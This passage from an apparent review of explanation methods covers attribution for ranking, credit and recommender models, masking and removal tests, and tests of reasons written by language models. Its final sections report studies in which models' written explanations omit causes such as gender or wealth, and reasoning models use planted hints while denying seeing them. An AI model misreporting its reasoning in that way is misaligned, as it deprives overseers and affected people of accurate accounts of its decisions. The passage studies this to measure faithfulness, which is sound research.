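The Shapley formula needs v to be a number, but a ranking model produces an ordered list. *RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) gets a number by replacing the absent features with background values in every item at once, then measuring how closely the new order matches the original. Its usual measure is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of items is in the same order as before and −1 if every pair is reversed.

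In the marketplace example, RankingSHAP reverses the conclusion of the score attribution. With only payment present, A still ranks above B, so tau is 1. With only relevance present, A and B tie, which can count as a tau of 0. Payment adds 1 whether it is added first or second, and relevance adds nothing, so payment gets all the credit for the ranking. RankingSHAP can also use other measures, such as changes among the top few items or in the position of a single item.

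Heuss and colleagues first tested RankingSHAP on a hiring model whose rules they had written themselves. The model added up scores for skills, experience and grades, then multiplied the total by 0.1 if a candidate lacked the job requirements, unless the candidate came from a favoured university. For candidates from another university, it multiplied the total by 0.7. They ran it on five invented lists of candidates.

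In one list every candidate met the requirements, so the requirements feature could not affect the order. RankingSHAP gave it a value close to zero, but ordinary SHAP did not, because meeting the requirements still raised each candidate's score. In another list the strongest candidate came from the university with the 0.7 penalty. Only RankingSHAP gave the university feature more credit there than in a list where the penalty did not apply. But ordinary SHAP also detected the bias in the list with a candidate from the favoured university.

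A larger test used two search-engine datasets, with 46 and 136 features per document. The researchers estimated the "true" listwise values from a very large sample and checked how well quicker methods ordered the features. RankingSHAP misplaced the three most important features by an average of 0.1 places on the smaller dataset and 0.7 on the larger one. An average of ordinary SHAP values misplaced them by 2.7 and 24.1 places. Ordinary SHAP is therefore a poor substitute for listwise attribution, especially with many features. But the "true" values use RankingSHAP's own definition of importance, so the test cannot show that the definition is right.

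*RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) uses a different v, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). NDCG measures a list's quality from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant items are near the top. RankSHAP takes the difference in NDCG between the full ranking and a ranking with all features at their baseline values, and divides it among the features.

This choice can hide an important cause. If human judges supplied the relevance ratings, they would presumably rate A and B equally. Both orders would then have the same NDCG, and RankSHAP would give zero credit to both relevance and payment, although payment alone decided the order. Without human ratings, the method can use the ranking model's own scores. Payment can then get credit again, because A's score is higher than B's.

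To test RankSHAP, Chowdhury and colleagues took 250 queries from each of two text collections and treated individual words as features. They rebuilt each ranking by adding up the attributions of the words in each document, then compared it with the original. On the MS MARCO collection, with a ranker based on the language model BERT, the tau for the top ten documents was 0.59 with RankSHAP, 0.45 with RankingSHAP and 0.12 with random attributions. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.59 means that about 80 per cent of document pairs were in the same order as in the original ranking. For the top 100 documents, RankSHAP's tau fell to 0.39, or about 70 per cent of pairs.

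Thirty people also tried to put five passages in the model's order after seeing the word attributions. Their average tau was 0.56 with RankSHAP, 0.52 with RankingSHAP and 0.23 with random attributions. RankSHAP's advantage over RankingSHAP is small for a study of this size.

Heuss and colleagues say that RankingSHAP inherits the Shapley axioms from SHAP, while Chowdhury and colleagues say that it violates all four of their ranking versions of the axioms. Heuss and colleagues appear to be right about the method as they define it, because Shapley's theorem applies to any measure that assigns a number to every set of features. Chowdhury and colleagues base their criticism on a different formula, which fits a simpler model to the ranking and uses Kendall's tau to compare the two. Both tau and NDCG can satisfy the axioms, so the axioms give no reason to prefer one over the other.

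Listwise attribution also takes more computation, because testing each feature set requires ranking the whole list again. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (Standke, Tziavelis and colleagues, 2026) studies how hard it is to calculate exact SHAP scores for the weights in a ranking formula. In its example, the formula ranks four items by adding two columns of numbers, each with a weight of 1 that could equally have been 2.

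Doubling only the second weight moves the last item to first place, while doubling only the first reverses the order of the top three. Both weights get 0.75 for their importance to the whole order. For their importance to the last item's position, the first gets 0.375 and the second gets −1.125, because keeping the second weight at 1 rules out the only combination that would put that item first.

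The difficulty of the calculation also depends on the question. For formulas that add up weighted columns, Standke and colleagues found an efficient exact method for the effect on Kendall's tau or on one item's position, if the numbers are whole and not too large. There is probably no such method for whether an item is in the top k, which matters to a seller who wants to be on the first page. That problem is "#P-hard", meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logical puzzle. These are worst-case results for formulas with any number of columns. If the number of columns is fixed, exact calculation is feasible in theory, though the work grows quickly with each column.

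Random sampling can estimate all the scores studied to within a fixed margin, such as 0.01. But for top-k membership, no efficient method can guarantee an estimate within a given percentage of the true value unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. A fixed margin may therefore be too coarse to detect a small but real effect. The results on how hard it is to compute exact scores also apply to removing whole columns, as RankingSHAP does. An auditor can reasonably demand an estimate with a stated margin of error, but often not an exact value.

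### What attributions cannot reveal about a model

A refused applicant may want to know whether a higher income would have raised her score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that inferring "yes" from a negative attribution for income, or "no" from an attribution of zero, can be no better than guessing.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are linear and "complete", meaning that they satisfy the efficiency axiom. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the input. The model must come from a class rich enough that its behaviour near one person can vary separately from its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The baseline must also include inputs some distance from the person, and the question must be about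 how the output changes near her.

A model with one input shows why this causes a problem. Suppose a lender scores people only on income, the applicant gets 0.7 and the average is 0.5. Efficiency requires the attribution for income to be 0.2. The score might keep rising with income, or it might peak just below the applicant's income and then fall. Both models can give her 0.7 and have an average of 0.5, so the attribution is 0.2 in both, but a pay rise would raise her score in the first and lower it in the second. When a model adds up a separate curve for each of several inputs, SHAP treats the curves separately, so the same ambiguity can arise for any input.

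Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on any rule that uses an attribution to decide whether a model behaves in a certain way. Suppose the rule is right at least 80 per cent of the time for every model that does behave that way. Then for some models that don't, it is right at most 20 per cent of the time. Someone who ignored the attribution and answered "yes" at random 80 per cent of the time would do just as well.

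The theorem therefore rules out using the attribution alone as a reliable guide to what an applicant should change, or to whether a model depends on a feature it should ignore. An attribution of zero could mean that the model doesn't use the feature, or that this applicant's value produces the same result as the baseline average.

The theorem does not show that the attributions are false, since 0.2 correctly describes the gap between the applicant and the average. It also does not apply to every model. In the marketplace formula, dividing relevance's credit of 0.24 by its distance from the baseline, 0.4, recovers the true weight of 0.6. A gradient, the model's slope at one point, can still show the effect of a very small change. Because the theorem covers worst cases, it does not establish how often attributions mislead people about the models lenders use.

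The most direct method, changing the input and running the model again, remains available. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that for a well-defined question, repeated runs can do better than complicated attribution methods. A lender that wants to tell an applicant what would have changed its decision should therefore test that change on the model rather than rely on attribution alone.

Retraining a model can also change the apparent reasons for its decisions. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider features that carry much the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed may produce equally good models, one relying more on income and the other on the ratio. A single ranking that puts one of these features above the other therefore cannot match both models. The proof takes four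 lines, and Caraker and colleagues checked it in the proof-checking language Lean.

They found unstable rankings of this kind in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the attributions of 25 or more separately trained models and reporting a tie where the features are interchangeable. They also warn that the main reason given in a credit notice could depend on chance.

That warning matters less for a lender, which has to explain the decision its model made. A reason can be accurate for that model even if a retrained one would have produced a different reason. The main ranking result also concerns a feature's overall importance to a model, not its effect on one applicant. The instability is a bigger problem for an auditor who examines one version of a model to draw conclusions about later versions. Averaging would not help the refused applicant much, because it describes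 a group of models, most of which never scored her.

### The case for a stated contrast

Defenders of Shapley values reply that an attribution is meaningful if it comes with a clear comparison. Merrick and Taly propose asking why the model produced this output and not another, and choosing reference inputs to match the question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) criticizes the method but also interprets the usual values as answering "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where f(x) is the output and E(f(x)) is the model's average output. It adds that there may be no real case with the average output. For example, the removals company's model gives only 0 or 1, so no applicant could score the average of 0.5.

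In the marketplace example, choosing a different comparison changes the reason for A's score:

| Why did A score higher than... | Baseline (relevance, payment) | Difference in score | Credit to relevance | Credit to payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the average product? | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| a product of average relevance whose seller pays the same? | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
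| item B? | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| an equally relevant product whose seller pays nothing? | (0.9, 0) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

All four answers are correct. Using B as the baseline also explains why A ranks above B, which the comparison with the average product could not. The defenders are right that attributions need not be arbitrary, and that many apparent contradictions between them disappear once we state the question each one answers.

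The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still applies when an explanation states its comparison. An applicant who knows why she scored 0.2 more than average still does not know what would happen if her income changed slightly. Stating the comparison also does not settle who should choose it. A marketplace that preferred not to mention payments could compare A with products whose sellers pay the same, and truthfully report that payment contributed nothing. Regulation B's commentary already gives lenders a similar choice of comparison group.

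Sarpong and Commey therefore say that studies using attributions should report the baseline and the other assumptions behind them, and they provide a ten-item checklist for doing so. Explanations for users need to state at least the baseline. Relevance gets 0.24 whether A is compared with the average product or with one whose seller pays the same, so a shopper who saw only that number could not tell whether the seller's payment had helped.

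## Experiments that remove the features an explanation cites

If a shop tells a customer that it ranked a product first because she buys it often, someone with access to the model can test this explanation by hiding how often she buys it and checking whether the product still ranks first. Researchers call this masking. As with attribution, the tester has to replace the hidden information with something, and the choice of replacement can change the result.

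### How a masking test works

Take an invented grocery service that scores products as

score = 0.8 × purchase rate + 0.2 × popularity.

The purchase rate is the share of the customer's past orders that contained the product, and popularity runs from 0 to 1. The explanation for each product is "You buy this often", so the tester replaces every purchase rate with a neutral value, such as 0.4, the median for all customers. The tester then runs the model again and compares the two rankings. The last column shows the same test for popularity, whose median is 0.6.

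| Product | Purchase rate | Popularity | Score | Score with purchase rate masked | Score with popularity masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Milk | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rice | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

Masking the purchase rate moves coffee from first place to last. Masking popularity leaves the order unchanged.

Researchers often measure the damage with NDCG, the measure of list quality that RankSHAP also uses. Here, each product the customer later buys scores 1/log₂(position + 1) points, which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.50 for third. NDCG is the list's total divided by the highest total any ordering could get. NDCG@5 counts only the first five places.

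If the customer's next order contains coffee but not milk or rice, the original ranking has an NDCG of 1 and the ranking without purchase rates has an NDCG of 0.5. This loss of 0.5 supports the explanation. But if she buys only milk, removing purchase rates raises NDCG from 0.63 to 1, a loss of −0.37, even though the purchase rate determined the original order in both cases. A loss measured against later purchases therefore shows whether a feature helped the model predict those purchases, which is not quite the same as whether it produced the ranking.

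When two features are correlated, masking one can leave the ranking unchanged because the other carries much of the same information. Suppose the service splits the purchase rate into two features, one for all orders and one for the last 90 days, each with a weight of 0.4. If the two rates are equal for these products, the split doesn't change the scores. Masking only the all-time rate now leaves coffee at 0.58, milk at 0.54 and rice at 0.36. The order stays the same, even though the masked feature supplied 0.36 of coffee's original 0.78.

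The result also depends on the replacement value, especially when the explanations for different products cite different features. Suppose only coffee's explanation mentions its purchase rate, so the tester masks only that number in the original model. Replacing it with 0.4 puts coffee second, 0 puts it last, and 0.7 keeps it first.

A stricter test checks the size of an attribution as well. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes "infidelity", which is the average of

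(predicted change in score − actual change in score)².

If an attribution implies that lowering coffee's purchase rate by 0.5 would cut its score by 0.3, and the score falls by 0.4, the squared error is 0.01. The tester chooses which changes to average this error over, so an attribution can have a low average error for small changes and a high one for large changes.

### Language-model reasons for grocery recommendations

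In *Beyond Ranking Accuracy*, Cao, Dombe and colleagues at Walmart (2026) used masking to examine reasons written by language models. The systems they studied predict which products a customer will buy again in the next order. They turned each purchase history into 28 features covering the rhythm, frequency and recency of purchases, the customer's general habits and the product's popularity. For each customer and product, they listed the feature values on an "evidence card" and gave it to GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model returned a score from 0 to 1, the names of exactly three features, and a short explanation for the customer.

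The study used two public grocery datasets, Instacart and DC, and one from the company's own platform. Instacart covers about 49,000 products and DC covers 910. Running the language models was expensive, so the researchers limited the test to 100 customers per dataset. They also trained two conventional rankers on the same 28 features: XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and a simple neural network.

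These rankers predicted purchases better than the language models. On Instacart, NDCG@5 was 0.696 for XGBoost, 0.657 for GPT-4o and 0.630 for a rule that ranked products by purchase rate. On DC, GPT-4o scored 0.566, below the rule's 0.627.

For the masking test, the researchers replaced each of the three cited features with its median in the training data and reran the conventional rankers. They compared the language models' choices of features with random choices and with those of two attribution methods. They applied TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, to XGBoost and integrated gradients to the neural network. The table shows how much XGBoost's NDCG@5 fell.

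| Source of the three features | Instacart | DC | Company data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.0065 | 0.0073 | 0.0188 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.0388 | 0.0841 | 0.1258 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.0361 | 0.1117 | 0.1470 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0116 | −0.0151 | 0.0735 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0459 | −0.0323 | 0.0589 |
| GPT-4o with a revised prompt | 0.0226 | 0.0115 | 0.1015 |

On Instacart, masking the features GPT-4o cited lowered the ranking score slightly more than masking TreeSHAP's. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4o chose better, because the difference of 0.0071 is about as large as the effect of masking random features, and masking TreeSHAP's features caused the larger loss at both NDCG@3 and NDCG@10. On DC, XGBoost ranked slightly better without the features GPT-4o cited, while masking TreeSHAP's lowered its score by 0.0841. GPT-4o's explanations could therefore sound equally reasonable on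 both datasets even though the features they cite are useful on only one.

On two datasets, removing the features that integrated gradients chose for the neural network reduced XGBoost's performance more than removing features chosen by examining XGBoost itself. A larger drop in performance therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an explanation is more faithful to the model. One possible reason is that the test gives high scores to features that predict purchases well in any model.

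The 28 features also overlap. They include purchase counts for the last 30, 60 and 90 days, and the time since the last purchase in both days and orders. The language models were prompted to choose the more direct of two redundant features, so masking the features they cited may often have left a near-copy in place. TreeSHAP had no such instruction. The test may therefore have understated the importance of the features the language models cited.

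Replacing values separately can also produce impossible customer records. If masking sets the time since the last purchase to the median of 30 days, a record could show that a product was in an order placed three days ago but was last bought 30 days ago. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) warns that tests of feature importance can force a model to make predictions in regions where it had no training data. Some of the loss may then come from the unrealistic input rather than the missing information.

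The revised prompt added percentiles to the evidence card to show, for example, how a product's purchase count compared with those of the customer's other products. This improved GPT-4o's citations on all 18 combinations of ranker and measure for the company data, but on only 7 of 18 for Instacart and 8 of 18 for DC. GPT-4o's own rankings did not improve overall, so a change can make a model's reasons more useful without making its recommendations more accurate.

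Cao and colleagues tested the citations on XGBoost and the neural network, not on the language models that wrote them, and they acknowledge that the results do not reveal a language model's internal reasoning. Finding out what caused GPT-4o's score would require deleting the three features from the evidence card and asking GPT-4o for a new score. The language models also did not see the conventional rankers' scores, so a shop that ranked with XGBoost and explained with GPT-4o would get a correct reason only if both models happened to rely on the same signals.

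The researchers separately checked whether 3,599 Instacart explanations matched the features cited alongside them. Precision was 0.951, so the text rarely added a type of reason that the citations did not support. Recall was 0.740, so the text left out about a quarter of the cited types. Numbers in the text matched the evidence card 99.6% of the time. But GPT-4o could write "You bought this in four of your last six orders" with the right numbers even if that fact had no effect on the ranking.

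### Removing items from a person's history

Many recommenders work from a list of things a person has watched, bought or clicked, and the explanation cites a few of them. Testing the explanation means deleting those items and running the recommender again.

Barkan and colleagues used four measures of this kind to evaluate SPINRec, their method of attributing recommendations to items in a user's history:

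- POS is the share of users for whom the recommended item stays near the top, for example in the top five, after the cited items are gone. Lower is better.
- DEL is the model's remaining confidence in the recommendation, as a fraction of its original confidence. Lower is better.
- INS is the model's confidence when the history contains only the cited items, again as a fraction of the original. Higher is better.
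- CDCG is 1/log₂(1 + new rank), which is 1 if the item still comes first and 0.5 if it comes third. Lower is better.

The researchers compared SPINRec with eight published methods on three recommenders. The first uses matrix factorisation, which represents users and items as lists of numbers and multiplies them. The second is a variational autoencoder, which compresses the user's history and then reconstructs it to predict other items. The third, neural collaborative filtering, combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. The table shows how often the top recommendation stayed in the top five after the researchers deleted the four items that each method ranked as most important. Of the eight published methods, FIA, which estimates each item's influence on the prediction, performed best on this measure.

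| Dataset and recommender | Most similar items | FIA | SPINRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films, matrix factorisation | 94.5% | 91.6% | 91.1% |
| MovieLens films, variational autoencoder | 90.6% | 75.2% | 68.7% |
| MovieLens films, neural collaborative filtering | 76.2% | 69.9% | 63.7% |
| Yahoo music, matrix factorisation | 58.6% | 49.2% | 45.8% |
| Yahoo music, variational autoencoder | 67.1% | 56.0% | 49.8% |
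| Yahoo music, neural collaborative filtering | 63.9% | 48.4% | 45.5% |

The "most similar items" column corresponds to a common kind of explanation, "similar to films you watched". Similarity did worse than SPINRec in every row, so it is a poor guide to which items mattered.

Even SPINRec's reasons were often not decisive. With matrix factorisation on MovieLens, deleting the four cited films from a user's history left 91 per cent of recommendations in the top five. For those recommendations, the statement "You would not have seen this without these four films" would have been false. The four films may still have contributed, because a long history can contain many other films that support the same recommendation.

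The measures can also give very different impressions of the same explanation. With the variational autoencoder on MovieLens, deleting the four films SPINRec cited left 68.5 per cent of the model's confidence. Yet with only those four films, the model was 4.52 times as confident as with the full history, as measured by the INS score. This is probably because the full history also supports many other recommendations. A history of four films may also be unlike those the model trained on. Either way, the cited films can be enough to produce a recommendation that the user would have seen without them.

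SPINRec has an advantage in such tests because it generates several candidate explanations and keeps the one with the best fidelity score. A version without this step left 77.0 per cent of the variational autoencoder's film recommendations in the top five, slightly worse than FIA's 75.2 per cent. This selection is sensible for a service that wants accurate explanations, but an auditor should then use a different test, because choosing explanations by their score on one test partly guarantees a good score on it.

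Another benchmark, *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation*, addresses the problem of unnatural inputs. Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026), at the bank Capital One, trained a model on complete histories and used it to produce the attributions. They then trained a second model of the same design on histories with 5 per cent of entries blanked at random, so that missing entries would be a normal part of its input. They divided each history into groups from the highest attribution to the lowest, masked one group at a time and recorded the second model's prediction. If the attributions are right, masking the highest groups lowers the prediction most, and the correlation between a group's attribution and the prediction after masking it is close to −1.

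On a short-video dataset, integrated gradients and a related method, GradientSHAP, reached correlations of −0.97 and −0.99. Some neural networks combine their inputs using attention weights, which researchers have often treated as a measure of importance. These weights did much worse. In a basic Transformer, their correlation was +0.93, so masking the videos with the most attention lowered the prediction least. With the same design on film ratings, the correlation was −0.95. Someone who wants to use attention as an explanation would therefore have to test it on each system.

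Although the method solves one problem, the second model is not the one that needs explaining. Caraker and colleagues found that two models trained on the same data can rely on different features. The correlations also use averages over all the test histories, so they do not show that the explanation for any one user is right.

### The 2022 counterfactual evaluation

Deleting films from a user's input does not remove what the recommender learned from them during training. Yao, Wang and Li (2022), in *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems*, therefore removed the cited films from the training data and trained the model again. Their "counterfactual proximity" score is

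highest score of any other film − score of the recommended film,

using the retrained model. If the recommended film now scores 0.75 and the best alternative scores 0.82, the result is 0.07. A positive result means that another film has taken first place. Because full retraining is slow, the researchers, all at ByteDance, also tried updating only the numbers that represent users, which gave similar results.

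They then checked whether people preferred explanations with high scores. They recruited 400 people online and excluded 16 for low-quality responses. Each participant imagined having watched nine films, saw a recommendation explained by three of them, and rated the explanation from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The survey repeated this for 12 explanations.

| Correlation with average ratings | Counterfactual proximity | Genre overlap |
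|---|---|---|
| Helps me understand why you recommended this film | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Helps me know more about the film | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Convinces me to watch it | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Helps me understand how the system works | 0.37 | 0.46 |

Counterfactual proximity matched participants' ratings better than genre overlap did on six of the seven qualities. The exception was understanding how the system works. Participants felt they understood it best when the reason suggested matching genres, and wrote comments such as "The genres are matched. I can understand it." But the recommender used matrix factorisation on users' ratings and had no information about genre. What it learned may still have been related to genre, since people who like one thriller often like others.

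Explanations with high counterfactual scores also got better ratings than those with low scores, such as 4.12 against 3.57 for understanding why the film was recommended. These results are weaker than they look from the number of participants. The correlations appear to be based on 12 explanations, and with so few, a correlation normally has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant. The comparison of high and low scores appears to involve one explanation of each kind, so differences between the films could explain the gap in ratings. The study is therefore modest evidence that people prefer faithful reasons, but it doesn't provide evidence that they can recognise them.

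### A customer's reasons and a model's reasons

Another common way to evaluate explanations is to compare them with customer reviews. Sani and colleagues, who developed FIRE, show that this method can fail badly even at comparing texts. One popular measure of similarity in meaning gave a score of 0.94 to "The beautiful rooms and spacious city view love I", a scrambled version of a hotel review.

A guest may praise the breakfast at a hotel recommended for its location, and a better measure of similarity would not solve this problem.

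FIRE's own evaluation partly has this problem. The researchers used a language model to identify the customer's need and the hotel's relevant feature in each review, then checked whether FIRE's explanation contained the same ones. On TripAdvisor data, the needs matched in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 46 per cent for the best alternative. The features matched in 24 per cent, compared with 22. These scores measure how closely the explanations resemble reviews. FIRE's design is a stronger argument for its faithfulness, because it gives its language model the features with the largest SHAP values.

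Sani and colleagues also count an explanation as a failure if it describes the customer's needs but no feature of the hotel. They report that this happens when all the most influential features concern the customer. But in such cases the omission may be accurate. Mentioning the hotel's pool would improve the explanation's structure but make it less faithful.

*Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* evaluates faithfulness to the model and to the customer separately. Its system, RecPIE, recommends places to visit on Google Maps. A language model writes one reason why the user might like a place and one why they might not. The recommender uses both reasons to predict a rating, so they can affect the recommendation, unlike a post-hoc explanation.

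Researchers tested whether RecPIE's explanations were faithful to its model by removing a place mentioned in the explanation from the user's history and measuring the change in the predicted rating. On average, this had 1.71 times as much effect as removing a random place that the explanation had not mentioned. The ratios for four other systems ranged from 1.04 to 1.49. RecPIE's explanations therefore tended to mention places that mattered to the prediction. But the unmentioned places still had more than half as much effect, so the explanations were far from complete.

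The researchers kept the explanation unchanged during this test, so after they removed a sushi restaurant from the history, the recommender could still use the explanation's mention of it. This could have hidden some of the restaurant's influence, much as a correlated feature would.

Testing whether an explanation matches a customer's own reasons requires asking customers for those reasons. *REASONER* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides a dataset in which real users labelled the reasons for recommendations. RecPIE's explanations came closer to these reasons than the other systems' explanations did, but covered only about 30 per cent of the aspects users mentioned, compared with 28 per cent for the best alternative.

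In a separate study, 566 participants picked the most informative of five explanations, and they chose RecPIE's 61.5 per cent of the time. The researchers note that, because participants were judging an imaginary visitor's history, the study measures whether an explanation seems plausible and relevant, not whether it identifies the participants' own motives.

A removal test and a survey can give different results and both be correct. An app might recommend a ramen bar because the user has visited two Japanese restaurants, while she goes because it is near her office. Removing those visits from her history could change the recommendation, even though she would give the location as her reason in a survey.

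*Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) argues that faithfulness should also include consistency with the user's preferences. That makes sense for helping someone choose, but it could hide a model's mistakes. If a system recommended a steakhouse to a vegetarian because of its steaks, an explanation based on the salads would match her preferences but misreport the cause. Someone trying to correct the system would need to know that the steaks led to the recommendation.

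### Explanation tools for credit models

Credit models raise the same problem with more serious consequences, because lenders may use explanation software to find the reasons they must give refused applicants. FinRegLab, an American nonprofit, and two Stanford professors published an early comparison of this software in April 2022, and *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) updated it. The comparison covered tools from seven companies, including Zest AI, H2O.ai and Fiddler, and several open-source tools.

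In FinRegLab's study, researchers applied the tools to a range of credit models built for the study. They checked, among other things, whether different tools gave consistent information when used to answer the same question about the same model. Consistency is useful because without it a lender could change the stated reason for a refusal by changing its software. But agreement does not prove that the tools are right, because they may share an unsuitable baseline.

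FinRegLab was cautiously positive about the tools overall. Its fact sheet, *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting*, says that they "hold promise" and that regulatory guidance could encourage more consistent and responsible use. The CFPB has since reduced its guidance by withdrawing its two circulars on complex credit models.

A lender can test the stated reasons for refusing a loan by changing the relevant factors and running the application again. It should test the reasons together as well as separately, and record the score as well as the decision. Suppose an applicant scores 45 and needs 60, and a longer credit history and a record without missed payments would each add 10 points. Changing either one alone still leads to a refusal, so a lender that checked only the decision would wrongly reject both reasons. Changing both would raise the score to 65 and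 get the loan approved.

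## Experiments on reasons written by language models

Researchers can also test reasons written by a language model by changing a cited factor and running the system again, but the results are harder to interpret. Because the reasons are free text, someone has to judge which factors they cite. The model may also answer the same question differently on different runs, so one changed answer is weak evidence that the factor mattered. The interpretation also depends on whether the model wrote the reason before or after choosing, or to explain another model's choice.

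### Three ways to produce a reason

The link between reason and result is weakest when a language model explains another model's ranking. *X-KGRank* (Rajpurohit and Patel, 2026) describes a film recommender of this kind. A model called LightGCN learns 128 numbers for each user and each film from about a million ratings, then multiplies the two sets of numbers to get the scores that set the final order. A language model then writes two sentences about each film. Its prompt contains the user's five highest-rated films and the recommended film's title and genre. For films in the less popular half of the catalogue, the prompt also contains a path linking the user to the film in a graph of ratings and genres. It does not include the score or the numbers used to calculate it.

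The system searches for the path separately and always supplies something. If it finds no direct chain of ratings, it looks for a shared genre, then for films that the same people rated. If those searches also fail, it supplies a placeholder.

In one demonstration, a user asked for a mind-bending thriller with plot twists. A text search, which replaced LightGCN in this case, suggested *What Lies Beneath*, a suitable thriller, and *Twister*, a film about tornado chasers that carries a "Thriller" tag. Both films got the same path, in which the user and another user had both rated *Girl, Interrupted*, so the path cannot explain why the system chose either film. The language model then described *Twister* as a mind-bending thriller with unexpected twists, which repeats the user's request.

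Rajpurohit and Patel also scored explanations for length, sentence structure, certain keywords and whether they mentioned a film title. On 16 cases, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 0.97 and the larger Mistral-7B averaged 0.94. Yet Qwen invented a director and a cast member for *52 Pick-Up*. Mistral correctly named the stars of *Batman Forever*, but that does not make its explanation faithful, because LightGCN had no information about actors.

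A model that explains its own choice is in a better position, since the same network produced both the choice and the explanation. But language models write text in sequence, so an explanation that comes after the answer cannot have influenced it. The explanation may describe what led to the answer, or it may be a good argument for whatever answer the model had already written.

A reader also cannot assume that the model did what its explanation describes. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), researchers asked three models whether pairs of records described the same thing, and how much each field had contributed. None of the models ran a formal attribution method. Claude's answers described an informal rule of thumb, ChatGPT-5's described using formal methods, and Llama 3.1 8B's described different methods for different records. A figure such as "income: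 +0.4" in a language model's written explanation is not a SHAP value, even if the explanation labels it as one.

In the remaining design, the model writes its reason before choosing a product. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy LLM-Based Recommendation via Rationale Integration*, built such a recommender at the South Korean telecoms company SK Telecom. They gave GPT-4o the purchase histories of Amazon customers, along with each customer's next purchase, and had it explain why that purchase made sense. After discarding incoherent reasons, they trained a much smaller model to read a history, write a reason and then name a product. Because the reason comes first, it could influence the choice, but finding out whether it does requires a separate test.

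### Changing one attribute

The main test of whether a written reason is faithful is to change one attribute in the input, see whether the choice changes, and then check whether the reason mentions that attribute.

In one example from *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man described as intelligent and compassionate, and candidate B was a 26-year-old woman described as helpful and good at solving problems. Across 100 runs, the model chose B 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it chose B only 30 per cent of the time. The explanations often cited skills and age, but never gender. One explanation for the original question gave B's problem-solving skills as the deciding factor, while one for the swapped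 question gave A's age and experience.

The test has four possible results:

| | The reason mentions gender | The reason does not mention gender |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping genders changes the choice | Consistent with a faithful reason | The reason omits a cause |
| Swapping genders does not change the choice | The reason may cite something that had no effect | Consistent with a faithful reason |

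The word "may" is necessary because a factor can contribute to a score without being enough on its own to change the decision, as with the loan applicant who needed two improvements to pass.

Matton and colleagues describe Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) as one of the first studies to document the problem. Turpin and colleagues took ambiguous questions about two people from a test of social bias and added weak evidence about each person, such as what they were doing or saying. Models that made a stereotyped choice could then cite this evidence to justify it, and their explanations sometimes hid the bias in this way.

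In 2025 Anthropic applied a similar idea to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Researchers put hints about the answer into the questions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that the models sometimes used a hint to reach their answer while explicitly denying that they had seen one.

Researchers disagree about whether written reasoning is unfaithful when it omits a hint that the model used. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning can still be faithful. This is a fair point about omissions, because the steps that the reasoning does describe may still have contributed to the answer, in which case it is incomplete but not false. However, a model that denies seeing a hint it used has written something false, and an auditor looking for discrimination would also care about the omissions.

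Matton and colleagues turned the test into a measurement. For each factor in a question, they calculated two numbers:

- The causal effect is how far the model's answers shift when the factor changes. It is 0 if the mix of answers stays the same.
- The mention rate is the share of explanations that imply the factor mattered.

Faithfulness is the correlation between how much each factor influences the model and how often its explanations mention that factor. It is close to 1 if explanations mention the influential factors most, and negative if they tend to mention less influential ones instead.

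One of their questions described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with the measurements while the rich man checked the oven, and the model had to say who was incompetent. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Factor | Causal effect | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
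| The men's wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

The correlation between these columns is −0.5, but Matton and colleagues estimate −0.34 because their statistical model also draws on the other questions. GPT-4o nearly always answered that it could not tell, and explained that the situation was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the references to wealth, it often chose the man asking for help, so the ambiguity was not the whole reason. Matton and colleagues think safety training had taught the model to avoid judging people once a question mentioned their social position. That behaviour may be desirable, but the explanation left out what triggered it.

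They tested three models on 30 social-bias questions and 30 medical exam questions, with 50 answers to each version of a question. The table gives the overall faithfulness scores, with 90 per cent credible intervals in brackets.

| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
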